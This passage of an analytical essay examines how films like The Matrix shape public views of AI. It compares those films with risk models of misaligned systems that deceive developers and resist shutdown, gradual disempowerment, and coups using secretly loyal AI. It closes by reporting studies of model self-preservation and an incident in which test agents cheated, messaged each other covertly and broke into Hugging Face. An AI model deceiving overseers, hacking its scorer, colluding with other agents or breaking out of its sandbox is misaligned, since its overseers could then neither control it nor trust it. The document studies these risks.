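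Science fiction also includes friendly machines. Someone who watches a lot of it will have seen Data in *Star Trek* as well as Skynet, and Brewer and colleagues think the effects of friendly and hostile machines may cancel out. This could explain why they found no overall link between viewing and support, but it can't easily explain why viewers in other surveys were more supportive than average, unless the friendly machines make a stronger impression.

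Even a hostile portrayal might help a technology by making it vivid. Brewer and Cuddy draw on David Kirby, who studies science in film and argues that a fictional technology can serve as a prototype, showing a large audience what it would look like and why someone might want it. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) was a horror story about virtual reality, yet it generated enthusiasm for developing the technology. By the same reasoning, *The Matrix* might make a viewer want to be able to learn kung fu in ten seconds. This effect is more plausible for virtual reality or mind uploading, which offer the user something, than for a machine army.

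News coverage may have affected how viewers interpreted what they saw. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories about AI from major American outlets between March and October 2020. Of these, 55% presented AI as a means of progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. A fan who read such coverage might conclude that Skynet was an exaggeration. If this explanation is right, the link between viewing and support should weaken or reverse when news coverage becomes more negative, so it may not have held since 2020.

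People can both support AI and fear it. In an older nationally representative survey of 1,541 people, those with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. That result doesn't contradict the others. Someone may want AI research to continue because it could cure diseases and still worry about machines escaping control. Brewer and colleagues asked about developing AI, funding research and banning it, but the answers wouldn't show whether a viewer who supports AI also expects it to take over eventually.

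### What people say has influenced them

*Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a study by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, includes a survey on where people get information about AI. Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 people in Poland in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out. Of those interviewed, 56% named the media, 35% conversations with friends and 30% science fiction films and series.

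Those who named films were less negative about AI. Among these 300 people, 24% had a negative attitude, compared with 33% of the whole sample, which works out to about 37% of everyone else. People with more education named films more often, and attitudes to AI also varied with education, so the report goes too far in concluding that films help people to develop a better attitude towards AI.

In the Polish survey, 47% of respondents said that the prospect of AI becoming independent of humans worried them, which is close to a fear of takeover. The report doesn't give a separate figure for people who learn about AI from films, so it doesn't show whether they worry more or less than others.

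In India, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, asked students at the Central University of Jammu more directly. Of the 151 who answered in March 2025, 67.5% agreed that science fiction films had influenced their views on AI, but only 13.9% agreed strongly. The abstract calls the films a "primary influence", but the students didn't rank them against lectures, news or using ChatGPT.

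The sample is also a problem. Fewer than a quarter of eligible students responded, and those interested in science fiction were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. Two-thirds of the respondents were studying computing or electronics. About half watched no more than two science fiction films a year, so films are less likely to have been the main source of their opinions.

The students were also not especially fearful. On a five-point scale, their agreement that AI would one day develop emotions and subjugate humans averaged 2.84, a little below the midpoint. They agreed much more strongly that AI could make life easier. If the films influenced them, they don't seem to have done much to make the students expect a machine rebellion.

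People are poor judges of what has influenced them. They may credit a film with an opinion that came from a teacher, or deny the influence of a film they quote all the time. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports the second kind of mistake in interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Fifty of the students brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

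People can bring up a film without believing that its future will come true. When asked to imagine a very negative future, one student answered only "Like the Matrix!" The same student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things that came to mind, but decided on reflection that the future wouldn't be like that. Vicsek and Pinter deliberately separated what people could imagine from what they expected. Most of the students thought that science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they placed the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films too gloomy.

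The students found good futures much harder to describe. They could borrow a plot with war and dictatorship for the bad ones, but their good futures consisted mostly of better healthcare and robots that do the washing-up. This suggests that a film might determine which future someone can picture in detail without changing what they expect, an influence the other surveys would miss.

The interviews also help explain how *The Matrix* could matter to people who have never seen it. Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, and one who had not watched *The Terminator* said it had influenced them anyway. Others knew about machine takeovers from internet jokes. Comparing viewers with non-viewers will therefore underestimate the influence of a film as famous as *The Matrix*. But the students were all young people in one city, and the interviewers had asked them to imagine extreme futures,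 which makes references to films more likely.

Pintér (2026) reviews research on science fiction and AI and concludes that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends strongly on context. The Budapest interviews give one example. Vicsek and Pinter carried out half of them in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become widely used. The students interviewed later relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience. Some thought the new systems made the old stories look exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently.

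Either reaction could have changed how people rate *The Matrix*. No nationally representative survey appears to have repeated the questions Nader and colleagues asked in 2020, so it is unclear whether more people now find the film realistic.

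## Experiments on killer robots and dystopian films

Experiments avoid the selection problem that weakens these surveys. One of the few experiments on hostile machines arose from a political argument about weapons.

### The argument over the name

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person's approval. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report against such weapons with "killer robots" in its title, and the following spring a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning the weapons. In *Forbes*, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex subject. Other critics thought that the public's fears came from dystopian films.

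These are different accusations. The words "killer robots" might frighten people who would otherwise be calm. Or people might already be afraid because they have seen *The Terminator*, in which case the campaign would get the same response under any name.

Campaigners had mixed feelings about the films. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events, and found them wary of science fiction. Carpenter had already written on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that, judging by conversations with campaigners, they chose the label "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and that it seemed to have worked. One reader replied that comic-book language might make the subject easy to belittle rather than frighten people, which is a reasonable worry for a group that needs diplomats to take it seriously.

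The campaign still used films when they suited it. In February 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The disarmament group Project Ploughshares defends fiction more openly in *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons*, arguing that civil society should invent scenarios because armed forces do so when they plan for the future.

Critics can also use science fiction to dismiss a concern without answering it. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger calls this the "sci-fi alibi", and Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may ignore real problems with AI because the problems sound like film plots. Whether fear from films explains opposition to autonomous weapons is a factual question, and the weapons could be a bad idea even if it does.

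### A thousand Americans and a list of films

In 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether wording affected their opinion of autonomous weapons. Half answered questions about "autonomous weapons" in dry military language, and half answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 39% were strongly opposed. The wording made almost no difference, within the survey's margin of error. Support for a ban campaign didn't depend on the campaign's name either.

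Kevin Young and Carpenter published a journal article in 2018 and summarised it for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of Hollywood hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample saw the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, as priming, and half saw it afterwards.

| Comparison | Result | Randomised? |
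|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" against "autonomous weapons" | No significant difference | Yes |
| Film list first against film list last, whole sample | No significant difference | Yes |
| Heavy science fiction viewers against other people | Heavy viewers more opposed | No |
| Film list first against film list last, heavy viewers only | More opposed when the list came first | The order was, but not who watches a lot of science fiction |

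The results for the whole sample are evidence against the claim that campaigners scared the public with a name, but they don't completely rule it out. With 500 people in each half and opinion split roughly evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect. The 2018 article may also have used the same respondents as the 2013 test, in which case the failure to find an effect of the label would be one result, not two.

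The link between heavy viewing and opposition is a correlation. Heavy viewers probably differ from other people in age, sex and politics, any of which could affect their opinion of a weapon. But a general fondness for technology, the usual explanation for why science fiction fans support AI, would reduce their opposition. In the 2020 survey by the University of Delaware, avid viewers were more likely than others to expect AI to do more good than harm. The two results are consistent if fans like AI in general but have seen enough films about armed robots to dislike that use of it.

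The effect of the film list on heavy viewers is harder to judge. Members of that group were randomly assigned to see the list first or not, so prior taste can't explain the difference. But Young and Carpenter describe these fans as a small part of the population. If the sample included 100 of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will also usually find one with an apparent effect. The result is interesting but needs to be replicated. Even if it holds up, it shows only that a reminder of the films changed what fans said a minute later.

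Michael Horowitz, who had run his own experiment on the subject, raised another problem in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so such surveys mix attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons. The 55% opposition therefore doesn't measure how many people fear machines that make their own decisions. This problem doesn't undermine the test of the label, because random assignment should put about as many pacifists in each half.

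Horowitz also distrusted open-ended questions, since people with unformed opinions give unstable answers and often can't explain their moral attitudes. Young and Carpenter rely on such answers when they argue that the public's fears are about the weapons themselves. Few respondents cited science fiction when explaining why they opposed the weapons, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. But a film could have made those reasons seem convincing without the respondent remembering it. A later survey experiment supports their argument better, since Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought the weapons were more prone to error than human-operated ones. People who were only reacting to *The Terminator* would have little reason to care about error rates.

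The claim that films made people afraid in the first place remains untested. Young and Carpenter could compare people who had just been reminded of the films with people who hadn't, but they had no group of Americans who grew up without the films. Almost every American adult in 2013 had heard of *The Terminator*, including those who read about "autonomous weapons" and saw the list of films last.

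### What *The Hunger Games* did to viewers

*The Matrix* is also a story about a justified revolt, and there is better experimental evidence on stories of that kind. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction using *The Hunger Games*, in which a tyrannical government forces children to kill each other on television and a girl becomes the face of a rebellion. Participants read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips, which ended with rebels bombing a government dam. A control group answered the questions without reading or watching any of this.

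About 970 people took part in the three experiments. In the first, a typical participant was in their early thirties, while the other two used mostly people of student age. Everyone rated how far various actions are justified "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The online appendix by Jones and Paris gives these averages for the 550 people who were in either the *Hunger Games* group or the control group and answered every question:

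| Action | *Hunger Games* | Control | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7 |

All the differences except the one for civil disobedience are statistically significant, although Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The effect is modest, since people who had just watched Katniss call for an uprising still rated armed rebellion much closer to "never" than to "always". The first experiment also included a group who read and watched parts of *Divergent*, another dystopian series. Their rating for armed rebellion was 10 points above the control group's, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to one story.

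In the third experiment, some participants read about and watched real protests in Thailand instead. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the Thailand group did. Fiction seems to have influenced participants more than real events did, perhaps because its viewers also felt much more inspired (45 out of 100, compared with 18). Participants who saw the fiction did not consider radical action significantly more effective than the control group did, so the fiction seems to have changed their views on what people are entitled to do more than their views on what works.

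Average trust in politicians was no lower in the *Hunger Games* group (39) than in the control group (37), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Jones and Paris had expected that people might also lose trust in politicians, as critics of dystopian fiction often assume.

### What this suggests about *The Matrix*

Watching *The Matrix* might make viewers slightly more willing to accept violence against an oppressive system. To side with its heroes, they have to accept more than they do in *The Hunger Games*. Morpheus warns Neo that many ordinary people depend on the system so much that they will fight to protect it. Neo and Trinity later shoot their way through a lobby full of human guards to rescue Morpheus, and the audience is meant to cheer them on.

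None of this requires the viewer to become more afraid of AI. Jones and Paris asked about governments, and people who use the red pill as a political metaphor have already replaced the machines with human enemies. The experiments fit that use of the film better than a fear of machine takeover. Someone who has learned to excuse revolt against injustice might even sympathise with the robots in *The Second Renaissance*, who rise against owners legally allowed to destroy them.

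The result on trust is a reason to doubt that *The Matrix* makes people suspicious of whoever is in charge. If watching 18 minutes of scenes about a murderous government doesn't reduce trust in real politicians, a film about murderous machines may not reduce trust in the companies that build AI. But the rulers in *The Hunger Games* are openly cruel, while those in *The Matrix* hide, and a story about deception might make viewers more suspicious. Jones and Paris didn't test a story in which the deception is as complete as it is in *The Matrix*.

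Less of this research applies to *Serial Experiments Lain*. Nobody in it leads a popular uprising, and the heroine solves the crisis by making everyone forget it. If the series affects its viewers, asking them about armed rebellion is unlikely to reveal the effect.

### A full-length robot film and a two-week wait

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested a whole film instead of clips. They showed 29 students *Robot and Frank* (2012), a gentle film about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy of similar length, unrelated to robots, about a man who says he has built a time machine. All 56 answered questions after the film and again about 16 days later.

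Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a humanlike service robot could do for elderly people. The difference hardly faded, from 1.00 point on a five-point scale straight after the film to 0.97 points two weeks later. Part of this may be recall, since one of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", which is easy to agree with after watching a robot do them in a film.

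Willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher among those who had seen the robot film, and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. Neither difference was significant. The sample was too small for a precise estimate, and the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own lives and principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers conclude that the film increased acceptance in this way. But they randomised only the film, and the other steps are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. A student who already liked robots might have given high scores on all the questions.

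Absorption in the story does not explain the results. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and the more absorbed viewers of the robot film did not respond differently from the less absorbed ones. This is another small piece of evidence against narrative transportation as the main way such films affect viewers, though with 29 viewers only a strong pattern would have shown up.

The robot in *Robot and Frank* is kind, and the researchers accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had more negative effects. They also cite two findings that make it risky to generalise their results to *The Matrix*. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it, so putting a machine in a story can make it less frightening. Rapp and colleagues found that people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about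 the real world, but less than they used information from an ordinary one. If that holds for films, audiences should learn more about robots from *Robot and Frank*, which is set in a recognisable near future, than from *The Matrix*.

Vicsek and Pinter found something close to a clearer picture without a change in attitude among students in Budapest, who could describe a machine takeover in detail but did not expect one. The interviews couldn't show that this picture came from films. Appel and colleagues did show that films were the source of a picture, though a much friendlier one.

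### Newer experiments with stories and articles

Recent experiments tend to use text, which is cheaper than film and easier to vary. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares packets of articles that describe AI systems in human terms with packets that don't, and adds a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society. Participants state their views before and after reading. Measuring the same person twice makes small changes easier to detect, which would have helped in the study of 56 students above. An experiment with films could copy this design, although participants who see the same questions twice may guess what the researcher is looking for.

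*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests something closer to fiction. Participants worked with an AI system to write a story about a future policy risk in which they themselves appear. The researchers compared them with people who read a ready-made scenario and with people who did a placebo task. Their supplementary results split the participants by whether they had a favourable or unfavourable view of AI beforehand:

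| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | Unfavourable to AI | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, against the ready-made scenario | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Study 1, against the placebo | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Study 2, against the ready-made scenario | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| Study 2, against the placebo | +0.76 | +0.62 |

None of the effects in the first study is clearly different from zero, but all of those in the second are. An effect of half a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research, would move an average person above about 69% of the comparison group. In both studies, writing the story also made the risk feel closer, even to people who disliked AI.

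If personal involvement made the difference, films are at a disadvantage. Viewers don't share Neo's problems, and the war in *The Matrix* is two centuries in the future. *Lain* might involve viewers more, because its teenage protagonist comes home from school, sits down at a computer and finds a rumour about herself. But these participants wrote about policy risks and did not watch anything, so the comparison with either work is speculative.

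### One viewing and decades of films

A single film can change political opinions. DW reports an experiment in which a docudrama about a wrongly convicted man on death row increased empathy with prisoners and support for reforming the American justice system. That film had some advantages over *The Matrix*, because it told a true story and viewers who were moved by it had an obvious policy to support.

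People who have watched films about hostile machines for decades are harder to study, because one more film may barely change their opinion even if the earlier ones changed it a lot. If each film closes a tenth of the gap between the viewer's opinion and the one in the film, and the gap starts at 50 points, the first film moves the viewer 5 points. After 22 films the viewer has moved about 45 points, and the next film moves them only about half a point. An experiment with 500 people in each group would probably miss a change that small, and the researcher might conclude that films have no effect on someone whose opinion came almost entirely from films.

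An experiment that asks its questions straight after the film can also overstate the effect that films have in ordinary life. If half of a film's effect disappears every month, someone who sees one such film a year will have lost almost all of it before seeing the next. Because the effect may fade like this, nobody can estimate the effect of a lifetime of films by multiplying the effect of one viewing. At 7 points per viewing, fifteen dystopian films would add 105 points, which is more than the scale allows.

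The data from Jones and Paris contain a hint about long exposure. Participants who knew *The Hunger Games* before the experiment scored about 8 points higher on an index of support for violent action, roughly as much as the experiment itself added. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the gap to 6 points. The gap could exist because the effect of the first encounter lasted, or because people who are more tolerant of violence like *The Hunger Games*.

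Researchers could learn more from teenagers who have seen few films about AI. They could show some of them *The Matrix*, show the rest an equally exciting film without machines, and ask both groups several months later whether they expect a takeover. That would measure the effect of a first exposure and how long it lasts, the two quantities missing from the calculations above. It still wouldn't measure the effect of a whole genre, because these teenagers would go on to see other films, including some with friendly robots, and would probably use AI systems every day.

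## How the two stories differ from technical models of AI risk

If films do make some people expect a machine takeover, it matters whether the films resemble the dangers that worry researchers. Researchers try to argue from risk models, which are stated chains of causes by which AI could do large-scale harm. Anyone can dispute or test each step. Three of these models cover much of the current debate about takeover, and none of them needs a machine that hates people.

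### A system with the wrong goal

The oldest of the three starts from misalignment, and runs roughly like this:

1. A developer trains an AI system that can plan over long periods and outperforms people at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or hacking.
2. Training leaves the system with a goal that differs from the one its developer intended. The difference may be too small to show up in tests.
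3. The system works out that some things would help with almost any goal, including more resources, continued operation and keeping its goal unchanged.
4. People could switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to deceive them or resist.
5. If it is capable enough, it gains control that people can't take back.

Researchers call the idea behind the third step instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has no last digit, so more computers always help, and anyone who might want those computers for something else is an obstacle, even if the system doesn't dislike them. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) concluded that nearly all serious accounts of the danger involve indifferent machines and dismiss malevolent ones as fantasy.

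The fourth step requires the system to know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore considers separately the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knows this could behave well until its developer releases it.

### People hand over control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a takeover in which no AI system has to seek power. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for each other. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide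 schools and extend political rights.

AI could remove that need. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that doesn't. Workers would stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the replacement more likely. As wages shrank, people would lose influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to defend themselves in the others.

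In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, although entertainment in virtual worlds might still be cheap. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which don't understand or influence the systems that feed them.

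Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the modelled society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. The model includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real people organise against changes that hurt them. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a bank by starting a run.

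Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect anyone who resists to fall behind competitors, and each loss of influence to make the next harder to prevent. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though a society could fight over AI and still lose control of it. By that standard, *The Second Renaissance* deserves some credit, because its humans go to war when they see machines overtaking their economy, which is the kind of reaction Jedlička finds missing.

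### A few people seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that AI could make these people unnecessary.

In one technical model of AI risk, somebody such as the head of an AI company or a government gains exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. This person uses it to build new systems that are secretly loyal to them. Each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next, and testers fail to find it. The armed forces adopt the systems, and the person then orders the systems to take over. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. A general strike might achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

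Davidson and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a takeover by misaligned AI and that many of the same precautions would help, such as monitoring AI systems and auditing them for hidden aims. If the leader stays in charge, however, it isn't a machine takeover. People discussing the post considered a less clear case, in which the leader only appears to be in charge while the AI systems find a human figurehead useful and are certain to prevail.

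### The models and the stories compared

| | Misaligned system | Gradual disempowerment | Coup using AI | *The Matrix* | *Lain* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training produces the wrong goal | Competition rewards replacing people | AI replaces the people a ruler depends on | Humans deny robots rights, then attack them | An engineer hides code in a network protocol |
| Motive | Any goal that more resources would serve | None needed | Human ambition or fear of rivals | Survival and grievance | Eiri's wish to be a god |
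| Must the machine be conscious? | No | No | No | Yes, for the robots' grievance to make sense | Probably, since Lain acts out of love |
| Speed | Disputed, often sudden | Years or decades | Long preparation, quick seizure | Decades of conflict, then war | Secret preparation, then a rapid collapse |
| Visibility | Low until too late | Easy to mistake for prosperity | Low until the coup | Open war, then a hidden simulation | Mostly hidden, then forgotten |
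| Use for humans | Little, once the system can manage alone | Less and less | The leader needs few of them | Energy | Worshippers, and minds to connect |
| Ending | Permanent loss of control | The same, with no clear turning point | Rule by a few people | A truce | Lain undoes the merger |

The machines in *The Matrix* have a grievance, which suggests that treating machines fairly would keep us safe. There may be other reasons to treat them fairly, but a system whose goal is to acquire computers for calculating pi has no grievance that anyone could resolve.

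The human batteries in *The Matrix* are misleading in a more comforting way. Machines that need people have to keep them alive, and Neo can bargain for peace because the machines need his help. In all three risk models, however, people are in danger partly because they have become less useful.

Both stories also give people a fair chance of winning. Films need this. In 2002 Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. But a capable misaligned system would have good reason to avoid a war it might lose, and in gradual disempowerment there is no enemy for a hero to defeat. The precautions against a coup are also hard to make a film about, because they are largely audits, computer security and rules about who can use which system.

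Eiri's scheme is surprisingly close to the coup model. His hidden code works like a secret loyalty built into AI systems that the armed forces will buy, because in both cases the victims themselves install the software that is used to defeat them.

Researchers still argue about whether AI systems should be built to refuse people as Lain refuses Eiri. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggested training AI systems to have good purposes and to resist anyone who tries to misuse them. Another replied that such a system might enforce its values on people who disagree, and that nobody could correct it if those values were terrible. *Lain* illustrates both sides, because nobody can make the heroine help Eiri or stop her from rewriting everyone's memory.

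*The Matrix* is closest to gradual disempowerment in its backstory, where Zero One outcompetes the human economies before the war. Cypher, who prefers the simulation, also resembles the people Kulveit and colleagues imagine in cheap virtual worlds. The misalignment model includes deception as well, but on a much smaller scale than the simulation, since a system would only have to convince its developer that it was safe.

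### The case against fictional evidence

Fictional evidence is an invented story treated as an observed case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, criticised its use in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (October 2007). When he tried to explain advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning the Terminator films or *The Matrix*. They treated the films more like history than prophecy, as if the war with the machines had happened on another planet and might happen again on ours.

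Yudkowsky thinks fiction is a bad starting point for forecasting, even for someone who knows that it isn't true. Writers choose events because they make a good story. They also have to choose one course of events, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

He also objects to asking whether AI will put people in capsules as in *The Matrix*, a scenario he calls a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick one out of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. After 98 bits, only four possibilities remain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility worth discussing, and a person who takes one from a film has skipped that step. Nobody has measured how many bits the plot of *The Matrix* contains, but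 the argument depends only on the number being large.

A simpler calculation shows why detailed stories are less likely than they feel. Suppose that a plot like that of *The Matrix* has six steps:

1. People build machines that are capable of revolt.
2. They refuse to give the machines rights.
3. The machines found their own state.
4. War breaks out.
5. The machines win.
6. They keep the survivors in a simulation.

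If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a 12% chance. It can still feel likelier than that because each detail helps the audience picture it. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways a break could happen and so can't be more likely.

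The 12% applies only to this one route to a takeover. If there were five such stories, each with a 12% chance and no two of which could both happen, the chance of one coming true would be about 60%. Splitting an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely, because people tend to give each step a modest probability and forget that the event could still happen in other ways if one step fails. Yudkowsky has also warned about this mistake.

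Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does the same kind of calculation for the misalignment model, and also uses six steps. Carlsmith's estimates run from whether people will be able to build sufficiently capable systems by 2070 (65%) to whether permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%):

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps, and he describes the numbers as subjective and unstable. Their main advantage over *The Matrix* is that a critic can see where to disagree and adjust the result. The first 40% is the probability that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. Someone who thinks it should be 80% can double the result to about 10%.

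### Stories that experts tell

Fiction can still help people notice possibilities. Eden has little patience with robot uprisings, but accepts that some science fiction has greatly improved our understanding of how AI might behave and what risks it poses. Eden also finds *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* subtler than the blockbusters. A viewer of *Lain* in 1998 could have wondered who controls the standards that computer networks depend on. Yudkowsky would reply that borrowing somebody else's imagination stops people from using their own. That is a risk, but many people would not have thought about the subject without a story, and they can check afterwards whether an idea makes sense.

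Experts also tell stories about AI risk. Davidson and colleagues end their summary with one set in 2030, in which Dr Nathan Reeves leads a US government project to build superintelligent AI. He makes the systems secretly loyal to himself, surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state. The name, the date and the robots make the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as described. The cattle in *Gradual Disempowerment* affect readers much as the pods in *The Matrix* do.

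Unlike the two stories, Davidson and colleagues' scenario comes with an argument that doesn't depend on it. Even if a reader finds the combat robots silly, it still matters whether testers could detect a secret loyalty. But readers may well remember Dr Reeves and forget the argument, in which case an expert's scenario would affect them much as a film would.

### Do language models want to survive?

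People can also turn real experiments into misleading stories. In her essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories about AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

One of Gefter's examples is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his telling, OpenAI's model GPT-4 needed to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person online and pretended to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 did make up the impairment, but according to the transcripts, the researchers had told it to hire somebody, given it an account and a false name, and communicated with the worker on its behalf.

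Gefter's other main example is a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In July 2025, he told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want researchers to shut it down. Gefter found that the testers had ordered the model to achieve its goal at all costs and had given it an email explaining how to copy itself. Hinton told her that his remarks came from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, so he and Gefter may have been discussing different tests.

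Hinton also gave her a version of the instrumental convergence argument: any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve its main goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like this, since somebody fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further and argued that only a system that has to maintain itself, as a living body does, could care about surviving.

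If Di Paolo is right, no machine like today's could fear death as B1-66ER does in *The Second Renaissance*. But a system can avoid being switched off without caring about it, just as a chess program protects its king. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such behaviour to a system's pursuit of a goal, combined with access to tools and awareness of its situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Mitchell's objection is harder to answer because it depends on what real systems do.

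The experimental evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model the same decision in two roles, as a system facing replacement and as the system that would replace it. A model that argues for whichever role it is given shows a bias, whatever it claims about its motives. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports that models sometimes broke instructions because doing so was useful for the task, but this was relatively rare and did not necessarily involve strategic planning against people.

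*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates self-preservation "weakly plausible" after considering two earlier studies. In one, the models could preserve their goal only by taking a harmful action, so they may just have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested for subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or slowly gathering resources.

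*Institutional AI* cites an earlier review that found no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking, and suggests that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be true, but anyone who explains missing evidence this way should also say what evidence would change their mind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Gefter concluded that there was no reason to fear that AI systems would trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people told them to. Three months later, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most detailed account of these agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with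 a colleague from another research group.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

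The agents already had a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they got those answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running this check, so the agents could have got full marks without breaking into anything.

METR had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent motive or motives.

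| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
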